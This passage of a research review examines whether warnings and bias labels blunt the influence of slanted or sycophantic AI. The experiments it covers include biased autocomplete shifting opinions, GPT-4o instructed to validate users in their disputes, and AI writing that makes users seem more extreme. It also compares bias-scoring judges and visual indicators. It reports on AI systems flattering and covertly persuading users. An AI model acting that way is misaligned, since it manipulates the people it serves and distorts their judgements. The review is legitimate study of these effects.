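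Another risk is that companies will withdraw instead of disclosing. Menčik (2026) reports in the Croatian newspaper *Glas Slavonije* that Meta and Google responded to the EU's advertising rules by pulling out of political advertising, which has become almost invisible online as a result (*Bruxelles želi potpunu transparentnost političkih oglasa, Meta i Google uzvraćaju povlačenjem*). The European Commission arranged a meeting for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the rules and discuss how to make compliance easier (*Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*). A disclosure rule for chatbots could similarly lead the large AI companies to refuse to host campaign chatbots, leaving them to operators who run freely available models on their own computers and ignore the rule.

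## When people are warned and still influenced

Specific warnings have also failed, mainly in experiments where the AI was helping people instead of arguing with them. In one, the AI completed people's sentences as they wrote, and in another, it told them they were right in a quarrel. In the second, people who read a warning trusted the chatbot a little less, but the warning hardly changed how they judged their own conduct.

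### A writing assistant with a hidden slant

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) followed up the 2023 experiment on AI-assisted writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and tested warnings in the second.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. The control group wrote unaided. The second group received suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed and could accept one by pressing the tab key. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and all of them favoured testing. The third group received no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before they started.

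People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group, on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect, although it contained the same arguments.

About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions were also closer to the AI's. This comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But those who accepted none probably included many opponents of testing, which should have pulled their average away from the AI's position.

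In the second experiment, 1,097 participants stated their opinions and, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the slanted suggestions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant typed "In my view", and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

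The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who were told nothing. The control group's opinions did not change, so drift between the two surveys can't explain the result. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

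Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to help, partly because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

### How specific was the warning?

Accounts of the warning differ. Williams-Ceci says it told people that the suggestions were biased. Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that his team told people to be careful because the AI would be biased. The magazine itself, however, describes a warning about misinformation. Science News compares it to ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" notice.

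If Science News described the warning correctly, its failure is unsurprising, because notices of that kind rarely change what people believe. The researchers describe a more specific warning, which said that this particular assistant was biased. But neither researcher mentions telling people which side it favoured or that somebody had instructed it to take a side. The experiment is therefore good evidence that telling people about a bias may not be enough, but much weaker evidence that disclosing the intent behind it would fail too.

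The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If participants were split evenly between unaided writing, an assistant without a notice, an early warning and a late one, each group had about 275 people. If their changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison's light message removed 23% of the shift in their experiment. A warning that worked equally well here would have reduced a half-point shift by only about 0.12 points, so it could easily have seemed useless.

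### A chatbot that takes the user's side

AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. It is a kind of bias towards the person asking the question rather than towards a political party.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy on 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, such as one about leaving someone out or meddling in someone's business. Each participant discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

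One group saw no notice. The other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery banner said that the chatbot was an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The longest banner added that this behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner, an "AI-generated" label, had no detectable effect on any measure. The flattery banner is closer to a directional label because it names the side the chatbot may favour, which is the user's own. It lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11. People also found the chatbot less objective (0.11) and were less inclined to use it again (0.15). The longest banner had similar effects and also lowered ratings of the answers' quality.

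After the chat, people rated whether their behaviour in the dispute was right or wrong. They also rated three statements about repairing the damage, such as "I should apologize for what happened." None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on either measure.

### Could the banners have worked a little?

A banner can have a useful effect even when the result isn't statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval for its effect excluded a benefit of that size or larger.

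The table shows their estimates in standard deviations, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means the banner helped.

| Banner | Felt less in the right | More willing to repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Flattery and its harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

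Only two of the six results, those for the basic and longest banners on willingness to repair the damage, clearly meet the researchers' own test for "no meaningful effect". The basic banner's interval for feeling in the right reaches the threshold, at least after rounding. The other three intervals extend past it, so those results are inconclusive. The abstract's wording, that the warnings did "not reliably reduce" the influence, fits these numbers, but the title's claim that they didn't shift it is too strong.

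The contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them is also less sharp than the title suggests. The longest banner made people rate the chatbot 0.11 standard deviations less objective and feel 0.09 standard deviations less in the right. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The better evidence for a contrast is that the same banner did not change people's willingness to repair the damage.

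The experiment also can't show what share of the influence the banners removed, because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot. An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), compared flattering AI with a version that didn't flatter and found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on that finding instead of repeating the comparison.

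The share of flattery's influence that a banner removes depends on how large that influence is. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that flattery makes people feel more in the right by 0.4 standard deviations and a banner reduces this by 0.09. The banner would remove 22% of the influence, about as much as the light message about ChatGPT's political lean. If flattery added only 0.2, the same banner would remove 45%.

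People also rated their own behaviour only once, after the chat. Many probably believed they were in the right before they started, and a banner about the chatbot would not have changed that.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels didn't stop flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to know whether the test could have detected a small benefit from the labels. A chatbot that agrees with everyone can make people more certain of their positions without changing where they fall on a 100-point scale, and most of the experiments on bias labels measured only the positions.

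### Warning people about what AI does to their opinions

Some people keep using slanted text even after reading that it may misrepresent them in ways they say they dislike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph for the same person from a numerical rating, some notes or the person's own draft. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their view, and chose whether they would use it or their own to explain their opinion.

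Readers who didn't know where the paragraphs came from rated the opinions in the AI-assisted ones 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. Even so, they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

To find out whether these writers just didn't know what AI could do to their opinions, the researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new people and added a pop-up notice. Writers who saw it had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. One version mentioned effects that people tend to welcome, such as clearer writing. Another mentioned unwelcome ones, including "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme." A third mentioned both. The remaining 170 people saw no notice.

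None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or preferred the AI's text. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept the distortion.

This is reasonable up to a point, but a writer can know that AI often exaggerates opinions without knowing whether it has exaggerated theirs. To tell, they would have to guess how strangers would read both versions. The notice gave the direction of the distortion but not its size, and it didn't refer to the specific paragraph on the screen. The experiment also measured what people did with the text, not whether their opinions shifted, so it gives no figure for the share of influence the warning removed to compare with the other studies.

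Readers who never see the notice are also at risk of being influenced. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, Röttger and colleagues compared AI-assisted paragraphs with paragraphs the same writers wrote on their own. The AI-assisted versions moved readers' opinions 2.87 points further when AI had most changed the impression the writer gave, but had no significant advantage when it had changed that impression little.

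Changing the model worked better than warning the writers, though adding 113 words to its prompt telling it to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. The researchers then had the model produce several drafts and trained two other models to help choose among them. One predicted how extreme each draft would seem to readers, and the other predicted the same for a paragraph by the writer. Choosing the draft whose prediction was closest to the one for the writer's paragraph reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4.

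With that improvement, people preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without it, perhaps because the new drafts also made them seem less confident and less clear. A developer who wants to keep its customers may therefore prefer to use a pop-up, even if it has no effect.

### Noticing a bias without a label

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* cites chatbot experiments as evidence that labelled answers can still do harm, but those experiments didn't test a label. Jillian Fisher led both the paper and the experiments.

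Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be biased. In one task, they learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary one. In the other, they acted as a city mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

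The biased versions clearly influenced people, even those from the other party. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. In the groups with a biased model, 54% said it probably or definitely had been. These people had shifted about as much as those who hadn't noticed the bias, and the researchers found no significant effect of noticing in either task.

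This is weak evidence about labels. Some of the 54% may have first thought about bias when they read the question, after they had made their decisions. A label would have warned them before they decided. The people who noticed the bias may also have differed from the others in ways that affected how easily the chatbot swayed them, such as how closely they read its answers. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the analysis shows only correlation.

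The groups were also small. The researchers analysed the parties separately, so each analysis included about 50 people who had noticed the bias and 43 who hadn't, and some of them had talked to a liberal model and others to a conservative one. The researchers warn that they may have had too few people to detect an effect.

The 2015 search engine experiment also suggests that how people behave when they notice a slant themselves doesn't reliably predict how people behave when someone points it out.

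*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* is still right that labels don't remove all of the influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide better evidence for this, since their intent disclosure left about half of the shift in place.

Fisher and colleagues' design would be a good basis for a proper test, since it already includes a neutral chatbot and only needs a label. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal version didn't move them any further. If a label on the liberal version had prevented any shift, people would have ended up further from the neutral result than they did without a label.

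### Did people persuade themselves by writing?

The warning about autocomplete may have failed because people's own essays persuaded them. Williams-Ceci gives Dolan three ways this could happen. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. They may have inferred their opinions from what they had written, as self-perception theory predicts. Or writing about one side's arguments may have made those arguments easier to recall later. She adds that the experiments weren't designed to tell these apart.

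In each case, a warning about the assistant directs suspicion at the wrong source, because people are much less likely to distrust an essay they believe is their own than to distrust an AI.

People who read the same arguments as a list, without the suggestions, moved less, which supports this explanation. Röttger and colleagues provide some indirect support. In 52% of the cases where writers in their main study preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves. People who think an AI has expressed their own view have little reason to discount it.

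This explanation fits less well for the people who accepted no suggestions, since none of the AI's sentences ended up in their essays. The suggestions may still have influenced which points they wrote about, or just reading the arguments may have been enough to sway them, as it is for readers of an ordinary chatbot answer.

Nobody tested the warning on people who read the list, which would have been the most useful comparison. If the warning had protected them, the act of writing would be the likely reason it failed for people who used the assistant. The warning's wording would be a more likely reason if it had also failed for people who read the list.

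Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning works only if it appears beside each suggestion. This is worth testing, but a constant reminder may not be enough, because Ibrahim and colleagues' banners stayed on screen for the whole conversation and still had no reliable effect on people's judgements of themselves.

Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows the original idea is his. His team didn't test this habit, but it should help more than a notice if writing is what changes people's minds.

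### Does flattery work through feeling?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their banners changed what people thought about the chatbot but did not reduce the emotional effect of flattery. Warned participants trusted the chatbot less than the others did, but felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Similarly, earlier research found that flattery between people can affect behaviour even when the recipient knows it is insincere.

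Other findings suggest that warmth alone isn't responsible. The Decoder reports that Cheng and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone, from warm and human-sounding to neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how much people blamed themselves or how willing they were to resolve the conflict. Even a neutral answer could have an emotional effect, since people may be relieved to read that they did nothing wrong.

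PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, starting with one in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. A later experiment, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated the effects of a chatbot's validation from those of the facts it presented. People became more extreme and more certain in their opinions mainly because of one-sided facts, and enjoyed the conversation mainly because of validation.

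If the same is true of personal disputes, the banners may have failed partly because they didn't supply the missing facts. Participants had told the chatbot their own version of events, and the banners didn't explain how the other person saw things. A participant who heeded the warning and ignored the chatbot's verdict would still have only their own version to go on.

Motivation probably also matters. Rathje and colleagues found that people tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The directional warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment said that ChatGPT leaned against the reader's party, which gave readers a reason to resist ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings said that the chatbot might be too kind to the reader, and a warning like that is much less pleasant to act on.

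### Did people think the warning was about somebody else?

A general warning may fail because readers think it applies to other people. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues offer it as another possible explanation for their results. Their banner addressed readers as "you", but it also used the word "may", which let people believe that the chatbot agreed with them because they were right.

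General warnings can't fail only because people exempt themselves. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, even though it didn't mention the reader or the conversation that followed.

The warning also affected more than stated opinions. In one of the experiments, people discussed housing with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured influence partly by having people choose whether $100 should go to a group working to prevent gentrification or a group promoting new housing.

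Their participants' trust in generative AI as a whole hardly changed. It fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100 more than in the unwarned group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost the reverse, with lower trust but no reliable change in influence. The two teams measured different kinds of trust, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't tell whether a warning protects people from whether it lowers their trust.

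Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label gives people a false sense that they understand the system, which makes them rely on it more. Their results don't support this well, since people who saw the flattery banners trusted the chatbot less and were less likely to want to use it again.

### When help doesn't look like persuasion

Whether a warning worked may have depended on what people thought the AI was doing. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants faced a chatbot that argued against them, which is easy to recognise as persuasion. Persuasion is harder to recognise when an assistant finishes a user's sentence or a chatbot offers reassurance after a quarrel, because both look like help.

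In both experiments, the AI had instructions to take a side, but the warnings, as the researchers describe them, didn't disclose this. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner said the chatbot "may" agree with the user, although the researchers had instructed it to. A notice that quoted the instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card did, might have worked better, but nobody has yet tried one on a writing assistant or a flattering chatbot.

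Even if such a notice worked in an experiment, it might not be the right remedy for everyday flattery. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions in AI writing most likely arise because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly. If flattery arises in the same way, developers would have to change how the model answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model could present several perspectives on a dispute, or ask questions that help people think it through before telling them they were right.

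## Can an answer's bias be scored, and do readers use the score?

A bias score would be the most precise notice a developer could put beside an answer, but the developer would have to calculate it for each answer, because the slant can depend on who is asking. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items about political disputes. In some runs, the model also received a description of the user's political group, such as older religious conservatives, but no opinion from the user. The description alone moved every model towards the position it associated with the group. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left on a scale from −10 to +10.

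The rating for each answer could come from the model that wrote it, from a separate program or from people.

### Asking the model about its own slant

The easiest method is to have the model add a line describing its answer's slant. But whatever slanted the answer may also slant the description, which is why Fisher and colleagues warned that self-examination could amplify a bias.

Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, give some evidence for this worry. They had seven fairly small models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics. They showed each model its own pairs of articles, without mentioning the original instructions, and asked which one it preferred. All seven chose the Democratic article more often. Microsoft's Phi-4 chose it 76% of the time, Mistral's model 59% and Cohere's 52%. When the researchers added a third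 article, written without political instructions, Mistral's model still chose the Democratic one half the time and the neutral one 28% of the time.

A model could prefer a slanted article and still describe its slant correctly, and all seven models are out of date. But a model that favours one side's framing could easily treat it as the normal way to discuss the subject, and then report a slant only when an answer leans the other way.

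### Using a classifier or an AI judge

A separate program that scores an answer's bias doesn't have to share the leanings of the model that wrote the answer. The older kind is a classifier, a small model that learns from texts people have labelled. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they can do badly on texts unlike the ones they learned from. The newer kind is an AI judge, a general language model like the graders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

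*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds with three people by having all of them sort a small set of political documents into left, centre and right.

| Rater | Average agreement with a human rater |
|---|---|
| Another human rater | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 55.6% |
| Llama 8B | 38.4% |
| PoliticalBiasBERT, a classifier | 34.7% |

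Picking one of the three categories at random would match a human rater about 33% of the time, so the classifier was hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o agreed with human raters almost as often as the raters agreed with each other. That is encouraging for AI judges but less so for bias labels, because the raters disagreed on more than a third of their comparisons.

AI judges may have political leanings, favour models from their own family, or change their verdict depending on which of two answers they read first. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) took precautions against all three problems. Its test gives a model the same invented international crime twice, with the aggressor and the victim swapped, and a judge rates how differently the model treated the two countries. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge only other companies' models, and had it read each pair of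 answers in both orders. They also repeated the judging with the countries' names hidden. This hardly changed Claude's scores, which suggests that the results weren't due to any political leanings it has about the countries.

Their method can't easily produce a label for a chatbot's user, though, because it needs two answers to compare. A developer could generate the second answer without showing it to the user, but many questions have no equivalent from the other side. For example, swapping names can't produce one for "Should the government raise the minimum wage?"

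### Asking people

Human raters seem the natural standard, since the label is meant for people, but they are far too slow to rate each answer before a user sees it. At most, they could rate a sample, which the developer would use to check or adjust an AI judge.

Human ratings of bias can be wrong. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, paid 75 people to compare a chatbot's answers to users who differed in sex, race or religion. To check the raters, one comparison used two identical summaries, and 26 of the 75 failed to report that there was no difference between them. Careful raters make mistakes too. Kennedy and colleagues asked people to identify the slant of articles that models had been instructed to write with a particular slant. Their answers were right 75% of the time, though some of the articles may not have carried the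 requested slant.

Human raters can also review an AI judge's ratings instead of producing their own. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that uses a language model to rate the political lean and tone of news articles. Reviewers read the model's ratings and decide whether they are reasonable. The researchers chose this method partly because sensible people often disagree when they rate a whole article independently. Reviewing saves time, but reviewers who have already seen a plausible rating may accept it too readily, so their approval is weaker evidence than two independent ratings that match.

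### Turning three ratings into one number

Suppose three AI judges rate the invented minimum-wage reply on a scale from −3 (strongly against an increase) to +3 (strongly for one). Two of them give it +3 because it leaves out every opposing argument. The third checks the claims, finds each one defensible and gives it 0. To display the result on a scale from −100 to +100, the developer uses this formula:

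displayed score = 100 × (average rating − zero point) ÷ 3

The average rating is +2. If the zero point is 0, the reader sees a score of +67, but there are other defensible choices.

| What counts as zero | Zero point on the judges' scale | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that gives both sides equal room | 0 | +67 |
| The view of the average voter, who in this example wants a modest increase | +1 | +33 |
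| The shared position of the main parties in a country where all of them want a large increase | +2 | 0 |

The answer and the ratings are the same in every row, yet one reader sees a strong slant and another sees none.

Disagreement between the judges matters as much. Without the third judge, the first row would show +100, and without one of the other two, it would show +50. Taking the middle rating instead of the average would also give +100. Readers can't see this disagreement from the score alone. Three judges who each gave the reply +2 would also produce +67, and ratings of +3, 0 and −3 would produce 0, the same score as if all three had found the answer balanced.

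A developer could also show the spread, for example "+67, with judges ranging from 0 to +100". This would be more honest, but it would do little to help readers decide how far to discount the answer.

Wang and colleagues think the problem of the zero point is more fundamental. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs systematically from the true value, and nobody knows the true value for a news article. They conclude that an individual article's bias can't be assessed directly, so their website combines the ratings of many articles and lets users compare publishers with one another.

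A chatbot's label could make a similar comparison, such as "more favourable to an increase than most chatbots' answers". This avoids choosing a zero point, but if most chatbots lean the same way, a considerably slanted answer would look typical. Another option is to use approval ratings like those Stray and colleagues collected, with zero meaning that both sides approve equally. The public would then set the zero point instead of the developer, but somebody would have to survey people about each answer or predict their responses.

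A bias score can look odd beside the text it describes, as in an example from Fu and colleagues. A user described as a conservative had complained about the cost of stricter air-quality rules. Llama 3.3 replied that such rules can heavily burden small businesses and families. It also called the rules well-intentioned and suggested a more balanced approach and support to help businesses adapt. Three AI judges gave this reply an average score of +8.5 out of 10, within the range for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first. The reply does lean right, but many readers would probably call the lean mild, and a score so close to the maximum might make them doubt the scoring.

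### How well do scores agree with people?

Researchers often report agreement as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Fu and colleagues had three volunteers from their laboratory in Taiwan place 100 answers on the American political spectrum, using a scale from −3 to +3. The volunteers' average ratings correlated at 0.626 with the average ratings from the three AI judges.

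The AI judges' scores are related to the human ratings, but only loosely. Someone who used the scores to predict the ratings would make errors only about 22% smaller than someone who gave every answer the average rating. Part of the mismatch comes from the human ratings, which are imprecise because each is an average of three volunteers' opinions. The researchers also chose answers from the part of their experiment where the AI judges disagreed most, so the judges may do better on ordinary answers.

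Correlation also doesn't measure constant differences. If a judge rated every answer three points too far to the right, its correlation with people's ratings wouldn't change, but every score shown to readers would be wrong.

Abboud and colleagues used a stricter measure, weighted kappa. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, with partial credit for near misses. Two people and two AI judges rated 50 pairs of answers. The researchers chose half the pairs at random and the other half because they had produced the most disagreement.

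| Raters | Weighted kappa, all pairs | Weighted kappa, random half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Both judges did fairly well on the random half, which better represents typical answers. They did much worse on difficult answers. Readers may need a label most there, since they can see an obvious slant for themselves.

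The 64% agreement in the study by Kim and colleagues looks less impressive by this measure, since it would correspond to an unweighted kappa of about 0.46 if the three categories were equally common. The comparison with *Poli-Bias* isn't exact, because its raters had detailed definitions of five kinds of bias, while sorting a document into left, centre or right leaves more to personal judgement. More detailed instructions might therefore improve agreement on slant, although people can agree on how to apply a rule without thinking it fair.

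Staab and colleagues also found that people use a narrower range of bias ratings than an AI judge. They kept the ratings of 47 people and compared them with GPT-5 mini's on a five-point scale. People's ratings rose with the judge's, but they saw more bias than it did in the answers it rated lowest and less in those it rated highest. The people had read only short summaries of the answers, which may have removed differences in tone. Some narrowing is also a statistical effect of any imperfect match between two sets of ratings. Whatever the cause, a label showing the judge's scores unchanged would look exaggerated to many readers at the top of the scale and too lenient at the bottom.

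When several people rated the same comparison, their ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.8 points, and two people differed from each other about as much as a person differed from the AI judge. This study was about bias by sex, race and religion, so its numbers may not apply to political slant.

### Why a good ranking can hide bad scores

AI judges are much better at comparing systems than at scoring individual answers. In *Poli-Bias*, Claude and GLM-4.7 ranked the seven models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But GLM-4.7 gave every model a higher bias score than Claude did, by 1.52 to 2.17 points on a 0-to-15 scale. Changing the judge could therefore change a model's score by about as much as the gap between the most and least even-handed models, which was 2.09 points by Claude's scores.

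Average scores are reliable because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge's error on one answer is typically 30 points on the scale from −100 to +100, and is too high as often as too low. Over 400 answers, the average would typically be off by about 1.5 points, which is easily accurate enough to distinguish a system that averages +5 from one that averages +15. But a single answer scored +20 could quite possibly deserve −10 or +50.

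Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel out, but they do little harm to a ranking if they affect every system equally. A reader who sees only one score can't rely on errors cancelling out or on a comparison between systems. Abboud and colleagues recommend using their scores to compare models and conditions, not to settle individual cases. Fu and colleagues focus on how much a model's score changes between conditions, assuming that each judge's own bias stays about the same.

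Another source of noise is the ordinary variation between one answer and the next, which explains some of what looks like bias in a particular answer. When Abboud and colleagues changed only the opening sentence of a prompt and kept the countries the same, the judge still found considerable inconsistency between the two answers. Swapping the countries in conflict scenarios added 1.24 points to that inconsistency.

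This supports using simpler labels. In the minimum-wage example, changing the judges moved the score between +50 and +100, but the reply was always scored as favouring an increase. A label giving only the direction of the bias would have stayed the same under most of these choices. It still wouldn't be reliable for every answer, because the people in the study by Kim and colleagues disagreed about direction, not size. Such disagreements are probably most common near the centre, where a developer could withhold the label unless all the judges agreed.

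### Gauges, bars and highlighted words

Even an accurate score is useful only if readers understand it. The closest experiments concern short news texts. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, compared six ways of showing bias to 214 Americans. Participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. A control group saw only the text, and the other groups each saw one kind of indicator with it:

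- a bar showing the percentage of biased words
- a gauge showing the same percentage, divided into low, medium and high bias
- grey highlighting on the biased words
- a political label placing the news outlet on a five-step scale from left to right
- the proportions of positive, negative and neutral sentiment
- a trust score of up to six shields.

Everyone then read six statements about abortion without any indicator and clicked on the words they considered biased. Hinterreiter compared their choices with those of three experienced annotators. The F1 score in the table combines the share of biased words a participant found with the share of their marked words that were biased, and a perfect score is 1.

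| Indicator seen earlier | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.427 |
| Bar | 0.430 |
| Political label | 0.446 |
| Sentiment | 0.474 |
| Trust score | 0.488 |
| Highlights | 0.510 |
| Gauge | 0.526 |

Only the highlights and the gauge made a statistically significant difference. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Hinterreiter estimates that each raised the score by 0.067. People who had seen the gauge found 38% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the control group, and were about as accurate in the words they marked. Only the highlights had a clear effect on a second measure, which separates the ability to recognise biased words from a general readiness to mark more words, so the gauge may mainly have taught people how much bias to expect.

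The groups had only about 30 people each, so the estimates are rough. The true gain from the gauge could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.13. The other indicators had no detectable effect, which may also be due to the small groups.

The gauge and the bar displayed the same number, but the bar didn't help people find biased words and made them rate the statements as less biased than the control group did. Hinterreiter suggests that people saw a bar 30% to 50% full and took it to mean there wasn't much bias. On the gauge, anything above 30% counted as high. A chatbot that displayed "Slant: +30" without explanation might reassure its readers in the same way.

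Adding categories solves this problem, but someone must also decide where to draw the lines between them. Hinterreiter set them at 10% and 30% after looking at the statements. Moving the lower line by 3 percentage points or the upper one by 5 would have put four of the 15 statements in a different category.

Indicators based on biased words would also miss much of the slant in chatbot answers. The minimum-wage reply has almost no loaded language, so a gauge would probably show low bias and a highlighter would have almost nothing to mark. Its slant lies in the arguments it leaves out. Fu and colleagues had their judges use a separate yes-or-no flag for answers that present one side's facts or arguments and omit the other's. A label based on such a flag could state that the answer omits the case against an increase. The developer could also list the missing arguments, but that would give the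 reader most of a balanced answer.

### Labels that teach and labels that tell

Larger experiments also found that marking biased words works better than marking political leaning. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, began with 470 people, who rated 23 sentences from the news and then another 23 on new topics. In the first set, one group saw yellow highlighting wherever experts had found a sentence biased, another saw highlighting from an AI classifier, and a control group saw none. On the second set, which had no highlighting, the group that had seen the experts' labels did better than the control group by 0.25 standard deviations. The group that had seen the AI's labels did better by 0.21, which just missed statistical significance. Since the two figures are close, the AI's labels may have been nearly as good for teaching. The control group also improved between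 the two sets, so practice alone helped somewhat.

The second experiment had 846 participants and used whole articles. In training, they compared two articles about an American gun trial. Depending on their group, they saw marks on biased sentences, biased phrases, phrases typical of the political left or right, or some combination of these, or saw no marks. They then looked for bias in an unmarked article about the James Webb space telescope.

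People who had seen marks on biased phrases were best at spotting bias, and also marking whole sentences didn't help them further. People who had seen political labels did slightly worse than those who hadn't. The researchers suspect that information about politics distracts from the wording. The effect was tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is better evidence that political labels don't teach people to spot bias than that they make people worse at it.

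While the political marks were still on the screen, 70.8% of people correctly identified the more biased of the two training articles, compared with 62.7% without the marks. No other kind of mark made a significant difference. This result may matter more for chatbots, because a developer can keep the label beside every answer instead of training readers. However, the improvement shows that people used the marks, and they would presumably have used them just as readily if the marks had been wrong.

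In an earlier and smaller study, *Enabling News Consumers to View and Understand Biased News Coverage* (Spinde, Hamborg and colleagues, 2021), 122 people read three political articles. Some saw plain text, and others saw highlights on the key facts, the framing, or biased language with an explanation of why it was biased. None of the displays had a strong effect on how biased people thought the articles were. The explained highlights did best, but their effect was significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally accept. Some participants first saw an overview page with articles from the left, centre and right, each with a bar showing the strength of its slanted language. This didn't significantly change how they judged the articles either.

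In Hinterreiter's experiment, both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from unbiased ones in statements that matched their views, and the indicators didn't remove this weakness. People who saw the trust score reported the lowest trust in the statements and the least willingness to share them, but they didn't become significantly better at finding bias. Like some of the chatbot warnings, the score may only have made people more suspicious.

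### From spotting bias to resisting it

These experiments measured whether people could spot bias, not whether a biased text changed their beliefs. In Epstein and colleagues' search engine experiment, the people who noticed the slant unprompted were still swayed by it. A gauge could therefore help readers find loaded words without reducing the text's influence on them.

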